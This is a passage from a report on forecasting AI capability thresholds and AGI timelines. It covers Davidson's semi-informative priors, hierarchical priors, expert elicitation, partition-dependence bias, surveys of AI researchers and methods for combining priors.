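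Here δ is a constant, and φ describes whether earlier progress makes later research easier or harder. In the solution, A is proportional to a power of R, the total researcher-years so far, so each 1% increase in R raises A by a fixed percentage. If each 1% increase in A is equally likely to bring AGI, then so is each 1% increase in R. Treating equal percentage increases in A as equally likely to bring AGI is a choice of scale. Davidson chose percentages because his uncertainty about the required effort spanned several orders of magnitude.

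He set the first-trial probability for this rule so that it would agree with the yearly rule in a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. AI research had been growing at about 11%, so the 16 years to 2036 counted as about 40 ordinary years of research, and the 64 years without success counted as about 160. This raised the chance by 2036 to 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%.

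For his third rule, a trial was a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest training run. He estimated that one doubling of total research was worth about five doublings of compute. The chance by 2036 was then 7% if the largest run cost $100 million by that year, and 13% if it cost $100 billion.

He got higher figures from biological comparisons. One used a log-uniform prior between 10^21 operations, enough to run a human brain for two weeks, and 10^41, his colleague's estimate for all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past. He reserved 20% of the probability for larger amounts and got 15% or 29%, depending on spending. Averaging these approaches gave him a central estimate of 15% for the compute rule.

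Davidson then gave each rule a weight and used Bayes' rule to reduce the weight of any rule that had assigned a high probability to AGI by 2020. For example, if rules with yearly first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1,000 start with equal weight, their weights after 64 years without AGI are 39% and 61%. The table shows his three overall settings.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly first-trial probability | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
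| Weight on a start time of about 2000 or later | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Weight on years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

If a forecaster allows that AGI may be impossible, a more optimistic starting assumption can lower the forecast instead of raising it. With 20% initially on "impossible" and the rest on the yearly rule, raising the first-trial probability from 1/50 to 1/10 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 7.9% to 5.9%. This happens because 64 years of failure is stronger evidence that AGI is impossible for a forecaster who expected quick success.

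### The objection that there was no first trial

Critics object that a "first trial" has no clear meaning and that the chance of success was never constant. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb, however many of them tried. By the early nineteenth century, Humphry Davy could make a wire glow, and several decades of improvements in materials and theory then made a practical bulb almost inevitable. Thomas Edison's search through thousands of filament materials looks like a series of similar trials, but it covered only a small part of that history.

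Davidson accepted that the assumption was unrealistic and tested how much it mattered. In one version, AGI required several independent achievements, which makes success in the early years very unlikely. With the chance of AGI within the first 100 years held at about 25%, the chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. He assumed only that at least one achievement was missing in 2020. If three were missing, each with a 50% first-trial probability and 64 years of failure, the chance by 2036 would be 0.8%.

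He also argued that one can drop the trials and treat the result as a probability distribution over the total effort required. This gives the first-trial probability a clear meaning, since 1/300 then corresponds to a median of 299 years, but it also removes the reason for using that particular curve. The forecaster has to defend a median, a width and a scale, just as Lifland does with his lognormal curve.

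### How the figures look in 2026

Davidson deliberately left what AI systems can do out of his rules. Epoch AI's trials on its own work showed that AI still fell short of his definition of AGI in 2026. After 70 years without AGI, his central yearly rule gives a 2.6% chance of AGI by 2036, down from 4.2%, mostly because fewer years remain. In 2021, Davidson calculated that his overall estimate would fall from 8% to 4.6% if there was no AGI by the end of 2025.

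Spending on compute has grown much faster than in Davidson's cautious scenario, where the largest training run up to 2036 cost $100 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations, which suggests that a few took at least that many. A run of 10^26 operations is over 300 times as large as GPT-3's, which was the largest when Davidson wrote. On a logarithmic scale, that is about three quarters of the growth he had allowed up to 2036.

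Those extra trials also count as failures. One of Davidson's biological comparisons gave a 50% chance of AGI by the time a training run used 10^24 operations, roughly the computation a human brain does in 30 years. Developers have since used a hundred times as many operations in a training run. If spending still reaches $100 billion by 2036, his main compute rule now gives about a 7% chance of AGI by then, down from 13% in 2021.

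Many forecasters have moved in the opposite direction because they use the evidence that Davidson left out. Lifland and colleagues, for example, reached a median of February 2027 for an AI that could replace human researchers. AGI arriving in 2027 would not refute the yearly rule, which in 1956 would have given a 19% chance of success by then. But the rule now gives 2027 itself only a 1 in 370 chance, and would do so even if AI had made no progress since 2021. The rule is therefore a reasonable starting point in a new field but a poor guide once systems come close to the goal.

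### Pooling earlier capabilities

A hierarchical prior is a prior whose parameters are uncertain and learned from a group of related cases. It suits a forecaster who has several earlier capabilities to learn from, each with its own threshold.

The following data are invented. Six earlier AI capabilities needed 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 doublings of the time horizon between their first demonstration and reliable use. The forecaster wants a prior for a seventh. Let d be the number of doublings a capability needs. The model has two levels:

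d for each capability ~ Normal(μ, τ²)
μ and τ ~ an upper-level prior

The first line says that the capabilities vary around a common centre μ with a spread of τ. The second expresses uncertainty about the centre and the spread, which the six cases reduce. If the upper-level prior is flat in μ and in the logarithm of τ, the interval for a new case is

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where m is the average of the n earlier cases and s is their standard deviation. The 1/n allows for uncertainty about the centre, and t allows for uncertainty about the spread. For an 80% interval, t is 1.48 with six cases and approaches 1.28 as the number of cases grows. The average here is 4 and the standard deviation is 1.79, so the 80% interval runs from about 1.1 to 6.9 doublings.

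A simpler method, called empirical Bayes, estimates μ and τ from the earlier cases and then treats those estimates as exact. This gives a range of 1.7 to 6.3 doublings, which is too narrow because six cases do not determine the spread precisely.

Now suppose the company's AI, with its 100-hour horizon, has just done the programmers' job for the first time in a demonstration. The median threshold for reliable replacement is four doublings higher, at 1,600 hours, which the frontier would reach in 16 months. The 80% interval runs from about 220 to 11,500 hours, and there is a 37% chance that the threshold is at most 1,000 hours.

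The same model can improve estimates for the earlier cases through partial pooling, which moves each uncertain measurement towards the group's average. The weight on a case's own measurement is τ²/(τ² + e²), where τ is the spread between cases and e is the standard error of that measurement. If e equalled τ for the figure of 7 doublings, its weight would be one half, and the estimate would move to 5.5. An estimate based on a precise measurement would hardly move.

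The forecaster still has to choose a scale for pooling. The six capabilities became reliable at horizons 4, 8, 8, 16, 32 and 128 times as long as those at which they were first demonstrated. Applied to these raw ratios, the same formula gives an 80% interval from −43 to 109 and a 28% probability of a negative ratio, which is impossible. Pooling the number of doublings works much better, but still gives a 5% probability that the seventh capability will become reliable before anyone has demonstrated it. Pooling the logarithm of the number of doublings removes that problem and gives an 80% interval of 1.8 to 7.4 doublings.

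### Learned priors in AI evaluation

Researchers who evaluate AI systems have begun to learn priors from earlier results, mainly so they can run fewer tests. Their experiments are useful here because researchers can check the priors against data.

Ergun and colleagues learned a prior from public results, and it did slightly worse than a flat one. It started from a system's average success rate on earlier benchmarks, with every benchmark counting equally. When the prior had the weight of two observations, its squared prediction error was 0.200, averaged over tests with between 0 and 31 results from the new benchmark. A weight of 32 observations raised the error to 0.229, not far below the 0.250 that comes from always predicting 50%. At that weight, the prior still accounted for about half of each prediction after 31 results.

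The result was weak partly because the earlier results were often uninformative. For 46 of the 79 system-benchmark pairs, the method had too little data on the system, so it used the average for all systems, which was close to 50%. Another possible reason is that a system's success rate on one benchmark may not predict its success rate well on a benchmark of a different difficulty.

In *BayesAME*, Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026) used more detailed information, grouping test problems by which earlier models had solved them. They assumed that a new model would perform similarly on groups with similar records, and set the prior average for each group from the share of earlier models that had solved it. They tested the method on seven benchmarks, including in a setting that resembles forecasting, where they removed the next-best 20% of models and predicted the performance of the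 ten best from much weaker ones. Over the whole range of test sizes, the method was more accurate than the alternatives in nearly all cases, and it generally improved with more earlier models.

When many problems had identical records, a single estimate determined the prediction for a large part of the benchmark, so any error in that estimate had a large effect. In those cases, Cordero Encinar and colleagues chose problems at random and used the new model's average score on them to correct the estimate. A forecaster cannot correct a prior on a capability threshold this way until an AI crosses the threshold.

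Pooling too broadly can also make results worse. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) fitted an ability model to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. Each problem had its own difficulty and slope, and all the parameters had hierarchical priors. They then used the fitted model to choose problems for six other language models at various points in training. With ten problems per benchmark, they predicted a language model's rank on a related benchmark with an average error of 10 places, compared with 20 for an earlier method. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the hierarchical priors, because they also changed how they scored and selected problems. A single ability scale for all six benchmarks gave worse results than a separate scale for each.

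### When earlier cases are alike

A hierarchical prior assumes exchangeability, the judgement that relabelling the cases would not change any probabilities. The cases can turn out differently, but the forecaster must have no reason beforehand to expect one particular case to have a higher value than another. Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if every case were an independent draw from one unknown distribution, which is how the two-level model treats the capabilities.

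Exchangeability is a form of indifference applied to cases instead of values, which makes it less vulnerable to the choice of scale. If seven capabilities are exchangeable in doublings, they are also exchangeable in ratios, because the same change of scale applies to all of them. Ignoring ties, each of the seven is equally likely to be the highest or the lowest. Before seeing any of the values, a forecaster should therefore give a 5/7 chance, or 71%, that the seventh will fall between the lowest and the highest of the other six. In the invented data, that range is 2 to 7 doublings, or 400 to 12,800 hours for the company.

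The 71% holds on every scale, but the forecaster needs a further assumption, such as the bell curve over doublings, to determine how probability is spread inside the range and how far it extends outside.

It can also be hard to justify treating the cases as alike. The six capabilities are on the list because AI eventually became reliable at them. If two others have improved by six doublings and still do not work reliably, leaving them out makes the seventh capability look closer than it is. The model can include each of them as a case that needs more than six doublings. A forecaster may also know that the seventh capability, replacing programmers, is harder than anything on the list. It is then not exchangeable with the others until the model accounts for difficulty, which requires a scale for difficulty too.

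### The regress to higher levels

The upper-level prior also needs a scale. The earlier calculation spread belief evenly over the logarithm of τ, but it could have used τ or τ². A third level could express uncertainty about this choice, but its prior would need a scale too, as would the prior at every further level.

The usual reply is that these choices matter less at each higher level. Prem Goel and Morris DeGroot proved in 1981 that, by several measures, data carry less information about the parameters at each higher level of a hierarchical model. Errors in upper-level priors are therefore hard to detect, but they also tend to have smaller effects. Two very different upper-level priors can imply similar priors for the next case, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the implied priors is never greater than that between the upper-level ones.

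This reply is weak when there are few cases. In 2006 the statistician Andrew Gelman examined data on test coaching in eight schools. A flat prior on the spread between schools worked well with all eight, but with only three schools it allowed implausibly large spreads. For so few groups, he recommended a prior that favours moderate values.

The invented data show the same effect. The table gives 80% intervals, in doublings, for a new capability. The three-case column uses only the values 2, 3 and 7, and the 60-case column repeats the full list ten times.

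| Upper-level prior flat in | 3 cases | 6 cases | 60 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the spread | −1.8 to 9.8 | 1.1 to 6.9 | 1.8 to 6.2 |
| Spread | −9.3 to 17.3 | 0.7 to 7.3 | 1.8 to 6.2 |
| Square of the spread | No finite total | −0.1 to 8.1 | 1.8 to 6.2 |

With 60 cases, the choice makes no visible difference. With six it changes the interval moderately, and with three it largely determines the answer. Forecasters of capability thresholds probably have closer to six comparable cases than 60.

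Goel and DeGroot's result also does not determine the scale on which the forecaster should pool the cases. The forecaster still has to choose, for example, between doublings and raw ratios at the lowest level of the model, where the choice has the most influence.

### A prior over the scale

A forecaster can treat the scale as another unknown. In 1964 the statisticians George Box and David Cox proposed a family of power transformations that includes many common scales:

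y = (x^λ − 1)/λ, or y = log x when λ is 0

If x is a time horizon in hours, setting λ to 1 gives a scale equivalent to hours, 0 gives the logarithm of hours, and −1 gives a scale equivalent to tasks per hour. Spreading belief evenly over y between 100 and 10,000 hours makes the chance that the company's threshold is at most 1,000 hours

1/(1 + 10^λ)

This gives the familiar 9%, 50% and 91%. A prior over λ averages across them, but we have to choose its range. The average is 50% if λ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, but 26% if it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

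Without earlier cases, a prior over λ therefore only replaces the problem of choosing a scale with that of choosing a prior over scales. With earlier cases, the forecaster can learn about λ by checking on which scale the cases look most like draws from a bell curve. For the six invented ratios, the likelihood under the best-fitting curve is almost 200 times as high on the logarithmic scale as on the raw one, but only about twice as high as on the reciprocal scale, which corresponds to tasks per hour. If the forecaster starts with equal weight on the three scales and judges each by its best-fitting curve alone, about two thirds of the weight ends up on the logarithm, one third on the reciprocal and less than 1% on the raw ratio.

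The two remaining scales lead to fairly similar results near the middle. The chance that the company's threshold is at most 1,000 hours is 37% on the logarithmic scale and 50% on the reciprocal one. The results differ much more for high thresholds. The 80% interval ends at about 11,500 hours on the logarithmic scale, but it has no upper end on the reciprocal scale because it includes zero tasks per hour.

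## Priors elicited from experts and forecasters

A forecaster with too few past cases can ask people who know programming and AI where they think the threshold lies. An elicited prior is built by a set procedure from the stated judgements of experts or forecasters. The procedure matters because experts rarely have a finished probability distribution in mind. They work one out while answering, and the questions influence the result.

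### Quantiles and chips

A quantile is a value that the unknown falls below with a stated probability, so the median is the 50% quantile. To elicit quantiles for T, the time horizon at which an AI can replace the company's programmers, an interviewer usually works from the outside in:

1. The expert names a lowest and a highest plausible value. Starting with these discourages the expert from settling on a best guess and then allowing too little room around it.
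2. The expert gives a median. The interviewer can check it by asking whether the expert would rather win a prize if T is below that value or above it.
3. The expert splits each half again, which gives the quartiles (the 25% and 75% quantiles).
4. The interviewer reads back what the answers imply, and the expert revises anything that looks wrong.

In the chips method, also called the roulette method, the interviewer divides the plausible range into bins and the expert distributes chips among them, for example 20 chips each worth 5% probability. Experts can see the shape of their belief and adjust it easily, although they cannot assign a bin a 1% chance when each chip is worth 5%.

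A consistent expert gives the same quantiles on every scale. If the expert instead assigns probabilities to bins, the interviewer has to choose a scale first in order to set the bin edges.

### Discussion or test questions

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), developed by the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, relies on discussion. The experts read a shared summary of the evidence and practise on an unrelated question. Each then privately gives quantiles or places chips. A facilitator shows everyone the resulting curves, and the experts explain their reasons. Finally, they agree on the curve that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to them, though they do not have to change their own minds.

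Discussion can reveal that experts interpreted the question differently. One might count an AI as replacing programmers even if people still review its code, while another might not. A confident speaker can also sway the group, so experts give their first answers privately.

Roger Cooke's method, known as the classical model, weights experts by their performance on test questions whose answers the organisers know. Each expert states 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every question. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the 5% quantile, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the 95% quantile. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much. On ten questions, an expert with one true answer below the 5% quantile, four in each middle range and one above the 95% quantile scores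 about 0.83. An overconfident expert with three below, two in each middle range and three above scores about 0.002.

The method multiplies calibration by an information score, which is higher for more concentrated distributions, and usually drops experts whose calibration is too low. The analyst chooses a uniform or log-uniform background for each question, and the information score is measured against it. If one expert puts 90% probability between 100 and 1,000 hours and another puts 90% between 1,000 and 10,000, they can be equally informative on the log-uniform background. The first expert gets a much higher information score on the uniform background, because 900 hours is a small part of the range.

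Good test questions are also hard to find for capability thresholds. The organisers could ask what a forthcoming model will score on a benchmark, but an expert who predicts scores well may not know what score shows that a model can do a job.

### Fitting a curve to the answers

An expert who gives three quantiles does not specify how probability is spread between or beyond them. The analyst fills in the rest by fitting a distribution, usually by picking a family and using least squares to find the member whose cumulative probabilities are closest to the expert's answers.

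Suppose an expert gives a median of 1,000 hours for T and quartiles of 400 and 2,500. A bell curve over hours fits badly and puts more than a fifth of its probability on negative horizons. A lognormal curve fits exactly, because the median is 2.5 times the lower quartile and the upper quartile is 2.5 times the median. A log-logistic curve, which has a similar shape but heavier tails, also fits exactly. The chance that T exceeds 10,000 hours is 4.5% on the lognormal curve and 5.9% on the log-logistic. For 100,000 hours, the chances are about 1 in 2,900 and 1 in 250, respectively.

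Eliciting quantiles still leaves a choice of scale, but that choice mostly affects the tails. If a decision depends on a tail, the interviewer should ask about that tail directly.

### People are partition dependent too

The principle of indifference assigns different probabilities when someone divides the possibilities differently. People's probability judgements change in the same way, even when they know something about the subject.

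In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Fox and Rottenstreich, 2003), people judged the probability of the same events under different question wordings. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two cases, that it will or it won't. Asking whether the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven. Among 94 people who answered three such pairs of questions, 49% of the answers to the many-case wording matched the equal share, such as 1/7, compared with 19% of the answers to the two-case wording.

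The effect also appeared when people had some relevant information. Seventy-three people read part of a recommendation letter for a job applicant and judged the applicant's chance of an offer. Their median estimate was 40% when the wording suggested two cases and 23% when it brought to mind the whole pool of applicants. In a study of choices, 23% of participants took a risky bet over a sure payment when the wording suggested two cases, and 11% did when it suggested thirty.

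These studies were small. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated four of them with 603 Americans. The effect on judgements mostly replicated but was usually smaller, and a question about share prices showed no clear effect. The effect on betting did not replicate, with 21% taking the bet under the two-case wording and 24% under the other. Partition dependence is therefore better established for stated probabilities than for choices.

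Expertise reduces partition dependence but does not remove it. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen reported five studies in 2005, covering both separate events and continuous quantities, in which answers moved towards equal shares for whatever cases the question listed. People who knew more about the subject showed less of this bias, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, lists similar findings for lawyers, doctors, car mechanics and options traders. The options traders chose consistently when they knew the odds, but became partition dependent when they had to judge the odds themselves.

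### Prediction markets

Markets might correct the bias, since a trader who notices a distorted price can profit from it. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, tested this with claims that pay out if a number falls in a given range. A claim's price can be read as a probability.

In a laboratory experiment, 192 people traded claims on financial, sports and weather events. The organisers divided each range of outcomes into four intervals, then merged the two lowest for one group of traders and the two highest for another. The Journalist's Resource's *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* reports that, for the temperature in Münster, claims on 20 to 23.9 degrees and on 24 degrees or more had prices of 0.354 and 0.496, totalling 0.85. A single claim on 20 degrees or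 more had a price of 0.707. On average, splitting a range raised its total price by 0.267 for financial events, 0.229 for sports and 0.149 for weather.

The bias also appeared among 456 people who bet for several weeks on basketball playoffs and the football World Cup. Field data also showed the bias. According to Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*, these data included 153 markets on economic statistics run by Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs, and 6.3 million racehorse starts. Bettors gave outsiders better chances in races with fewer horses. The field data weren't randomised, so other explanations are possible, but the results of the controlled experiments are hard to explain without the bias.

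A prediction market on a capability threshold would probably have the same problem. Splitting "2028 to 2030" into three separate years could make the threshold look more likely to be reached in that period.

### A model of the bias

Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a stated probability as a mixture of equal shares and the person's real belief:

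stated probability = w/k + (1 − w)b

In this model, an expert's stated probability for a bin is w/k + (1 − w)b, where k is the number of bins, b is the expert's real belief and w is the weight on equal shares. If w is 0.4 and b is 10%, the stated probability is 0.2 + 0.06, or 26%, with two bins and about 0.07 + 0.06, or 13%, with six. The stated probability halves even though the expert's belief is the same.

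If two groups have the same beliefs but see different wordings, subtracting one group's answer from the other's cancels the belief. The difference that remains is w times the difference in equal shares, so we can estimate w. The table gives the weights estimated from the medians in Ding and Feldman's replication. These weights are this report's own calculation and assume that w is the same for everyone answering a given question.

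| Event | Median, two-case wording | Median, many-case wording | Equal share, many-case wording | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 24% | 15% | 14% | 0.25 |
| A given team has the top score | 20% | 15% | 14% | 0.14 |
| A given share rises most | 10% | 5% | 3% | 0.11 |
| The hottest day is a weekday | 60% | 71% | 71% | 0.51 |
| The applicant gets the job | 70% | 50% | 10% | 0.50 |

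The same reasoning applies to the laboratory markets. Each group traded three claims, so splitting a range raised its equal share from one third to two thirds and should have raised its price by w/3. If prices add up to 1, the implied weights are 0.80 for finance, 0.69 for sports and 0.45 for weather. A weight of 0.4 is therefore plausible, but an analyst can't use a single weight to correct every answer.

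Suleymanov reaches a similar conclusion with a different formula, which raises each real probability to a power λ and rescales the results to add up to 1. People report their real beliefs when λ is 1 and equal probabilities when it is 0. When λ is 1/2, a real belief of 10% is reported as 25% with two cases and 13% with six if the other five are equally likely, much like the mixture. Suleymanov tested the formula on judgements about coin flips. Using a single λ for all questions fitted better overall than assuming no bias, but worse for some ways of dividing the outcomes.

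The two formulas differ most for unlikely events. If an expert's real probability for an event is 0.1%, the mixture predicts that the expert will state 20% when asked about it as a yes-or-no question, while the power formula predicts 3%. Small stated probabilities are therefore particularly hard to correct.

Because of partition dependence, the results of the chips method depend on the choice of scale. Suppose an expert really believes there is a 50% chance that T is at most 1,000 hours, and w is 0.4. The interviewer divides the range from 100 to 10,000 hours into bins of equal width on some scale.

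| Bins of equal width in | Bins at or below 1,000 hours | Stated chance that T is at most 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 1 of 11 | 34% |
| Logarithm of hours | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Tasks per hour | 10 of 11 | 66% |

Spreading belief evenly over these scales gave 9%, 50% and 91%. Asking an expert narrows the disagreement, but some of it remains because of how the bins are chosen, and readers of the final forecast are unlikely to notice it. Checking that the answers add up to 100% will not reveal it either. In the replication, people's probabilities for an event and its opposite usually added up to 100% even though the wording affected them.

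### What happens in surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, has randomly assigned them to different versions of its questions since 2016. Some respondents give the year by which an event has a stated probability, and others give its probability by a stated year. In 2016, researchers asked for the year by which human-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving gave a median of 40 years away. Those asked for the probability that it would arrive within 40 years gave a median of 30%.

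This gap may exist because the probability version also asked about nearer dates, and respondents started from their low answers for those dates and adjusted too little. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, found such carryover from earlier answers in experts' responses to probability questionnaires. Its size depended on the order of the questions and on whether they shared a page. A pull towards equal shares does not explain the gap, since the equal share of a yes-or-no question is 50%.

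In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, some respondents forecast when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others forecast when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also be able to do every job. Slow adoption does not explain the 69-year gap, because both questions were about what is technically possible. The gap is also unlikely to be due to chance, since it was about 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022.

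The occupation version first asked respondents about particular jobs and then had them think of one that would be among the last to be automated. This may have brought obstacles to mind that the task version did not. But the two versions also differed in wording, so the survey cannot separate the effect of the wording from that of the earlier questions. The survey team calculated the dates 2047 and 2116 by fitting a curve to each person's answers, averaging the curves and finding the year at which the average reached 50%, so these are not dates that a typical respondent gave. They also depend on the choice of curve, especially when they fall beyond the dates in the questions.

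The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has regularly surveyed several hundred experts since 2025. In one question, experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and forecast what share of the panel will eventually choose each as the closest match. Their average for "rapid" was 23%. That average could reflect a real belief of 23% with no bias, or a real belief of 16% combined with a weight of 0.4 on equal shares for the three cases. Distinguishing these explanations requires randomly varying the cases, so forecasts from one version of a question cannot show whether the effect persists among AI experts.

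### From benchmark scores to real-world risk

In some recent studies, experts link a benchmark score to its consequences outside the test, which comes close to eliciting a threshold. If experts say how likely a capability is at several scores, their answers give points on the threshold's cumulative distribution over the benchmark's scale.

In 2025 Malcolm Murray and colleagues ran a pilot study in which experts estimated probabilities in a model of AI-assisted cyberattacks, using information from Cybench, a benchmark of problems from hacking competitions. The experts were able to produce estimates, but there were no real outcomes to check them against. A larger project later that year built nine models of cyberattacks. Experts judged how AI with a given score on Cybench or BountyBench, another security benchmark, would change the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage.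 Breaking an attack into steps gives experts more concrete questions, but also more yes-or-no questions. If their answers were pulled towards 50%, the estimate for every unlikely step would be raised, and the model multiplies those estimates together.

The Forecasting Research Institute studied biological risk the same way, with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This estimate rose to 1.5% if an AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most experts did not expect AI to do so before 2030, but the institute and the test's developers found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level.

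The experts had underestimated the best current score, which anyone with access to the test and the model could measure. Their judgement about what the score means for epidemics is much harder to check. An interviewer can prevent the underestimate by telling experts the latest scores before they answer, but the experts may still misjudge the consequences, and that error matters more for the threshold.

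### Language models as a source of priors

Language models can answer many elicitation questions cheaply. The second cyberattack project used both human experts and simulated ones, which are language models prompted to play specialists. Using simulated experts makes many more estimates possible, but agreement between the two groups would not show that either is right.

Researchers have tested priors written by language models against data. In 2025 Michael Riegler and colleagues had Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o-mini suggest priors for studies of heart disease and the strength of concrete. All three got the direction of every relationship right, but their more specific priors were often too narrow. Alexander Capstick and colleagues found that priors from a language model could reduce prediction errors when data were scarce. In a study of urinary infections in people with dementia,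 the priors saved more than six months of labelling work. Both studies concerned relationships with a long research literature, but no such literature exists on where an uncrossed capability threshold lies.

Forecasting scientific advances is a closer comparison. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions made from 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026. On events after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 chose the right technical approach from four options 79% of the time. It correctly predicted whether a described advance would happen by a given date only 49% of the time, and no model exceeded 53%, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%.

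All six models also expected advances later than they came, by an average of 5 to 36 months. GPT-5.4 predicted that one finding about opioid drugs would appear in November 2029, when it actually appeared in December 2025. Letting models search for information from before their cutoff dates improved the forecasts but did not remove the errors. Stronger models released since then may do better. Even so, a forecaster who wants a prior from a language model should first test it on similar questions with known answers, because a model that can explain how an advance might work may still be poor at judging when it will arrive.

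Language models have one advantage as subjects because an analyst can ask a model the same question in hundreds of separate conversations, using different bins, without any answer influencing the next. This measures the model's partition dependence, but it does not give the model knowledge it lacks.

### Reducing the effect of the questions

In 1998, the statisticians Joseph Kadane and Lara Wolfson advised interviewers to ask about observable events rather than the parameters of a model. Few programmers could say how wide a lognormal curve should be, but they can say how likely the company is to run successfully without programmers after a trial of a 1,000-hour AI. If the answer is 40%, and a good enough AI would still fail its trial one time in five, the implied chance that T is at most 1,000 hours is 0.4/0.8, or 50%. The support for this approach comes mainly from practice and common sense.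 Such questions are easier to understand, but their wording can still bias the answers.

The model of partition dependence suggests a more specific correction. Suppose an expert believes T has a 20% chance of being at most 1,000 hours and a 50% chance of being at most 3,000, and w is 0.4. Asked a yes-or-no question about each limit, the expert would answer 32% and 50%. Both answers include 20 points from equal shares, which cancel when we subtract. That leaves 18% for the range between the limits, which is still below the expert's real belief of 30%. Asked directly whether T lies in that range, the expert would answer 38%. The 20-point difference between 38% and 18% is w/2, so we can infer that w is 0.4 and divide 18% by 0.6 to recover the real belief.

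Clemen and Ulu report preliminary evidence that a simple method based on this kind of subtraction reduces partition dependence. Suleymanov's results on the coin-flip data give some further support. A single bias strength worked well for all two-case questions, and the beliefs recovered from those questions improved predictions for questions with more cases. But an expert who has just answered two questions may adjust the third answer to match. Prava and colleagues found that this carryover persisted even with careful questionnaire design, so they recommend estimating its size and correcting for it.

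Varying the bins works on the same principle. The expert in the earlier table gave a 34% chance that T is at most 1,000 hours when the bins had equal width in hours, and 66% when they had equal width in tasks per hour. The equal shares are 1/11 and 10/11, so the two answers imply a w of 0.4 and a real belief of 50%. Randomly assigning experts in a large panel to different bins avoids carryover. With only a few experts, differences of opinion would outweigh the effect of the bins.

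An interviewer can also use two scales with the same person and have them reconcile the answers. An expert might give a median of 1,000 hours and then, on another day, give a 30% chance that T is at most 1,000 hours. It is better to show the expert the conflict and ask which answer they can defend than to average the two, which would give both wordings equal influence whether or not that is justified. The expert may find that one wording made them think of writing code and the other of running a whole project.

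"Already passed" and "never on this measure" need separate questions because experts can't express either by giving quantiles for T. Experts can easily overlook the possibility that AI has already reached a level, as the biological risk study shows. But a separate question can inflate the answer. If an expert's real probability of "never" is 2% and w is 0.4, a yes-or-no question yields about 21%, while including "never" as one of eight bins yields about 6%. Asking some experts one way and some the other would show how much the format affects the answer.

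Once the probabilities of "already passed" and "never" are set, the expert's quantiles apply only to the remaining cases. With 5% on "already passed", 10% on "never" and a median of 1,000 hours for the remaining 85%, the probability that T is at most 1,000 hours is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.5, or about 48%.

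## Combining priors and reporting the range that remains

The methods above can leave a forecaster with several defensible priors that disagree. For the company and its programmers, the chance that the threshold T is at most 1,000 hours is 9%, 50% or 91%, depending on whether the forecaster spreads belief evenly over hours, their logarithm or tasks per hour. The forecaster can merge these priors into one distribution, or keep them separate and report a range.

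### Averaging probabilities or quantiles

A mixture, also called a linear pool, averages the probabilities that the priors give to each event. If the three priors have weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1, then

P(T ≤ t) = w₁P₁(T ≤ t) + w₂P₂(T ≤ t) + w₃P₃(T ≤ t)

With equal weights, the chance that T is at most 1,000 hours is 50%.

Forecasters get the same result whether they convert the priors to a new scale before or after mixing them, because each prior gives an event the same probability in any units and the mixture is a weighted average of those probabilities. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes a more flexible method with the same property. This method passes the mixture's cumulative probabilities through an adjustable curve to make the result wider or narrower. Setting the curve requires a record of past forecasts, which nobody has for a threshold that hasn't been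 crossed.

The average of the priors' medians, or of any other quantile, depends on the scale used. The three medians are 5,050, 1,000 and 198 hours. Their average is 2,083 hours, but when converted back to hours, the average of their logarithms gives 1,000 and the average in tasks per hour gives 480. The table compares the results for three quantiles.

| Method, with equal weights | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
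|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, on any scale | 131 hours | 1,000 hours | 7,640 hours |
| Quantiles averaged in hours | 453 hours | 2,083 hours | 5,412 hours |
| Quantiles averaged in log hours | 268 hours | 1,000 hours | 3,736 hours |
| Quantiles averaged in tasks per hour | 185 hours | 480 hours | 2,207 hours |

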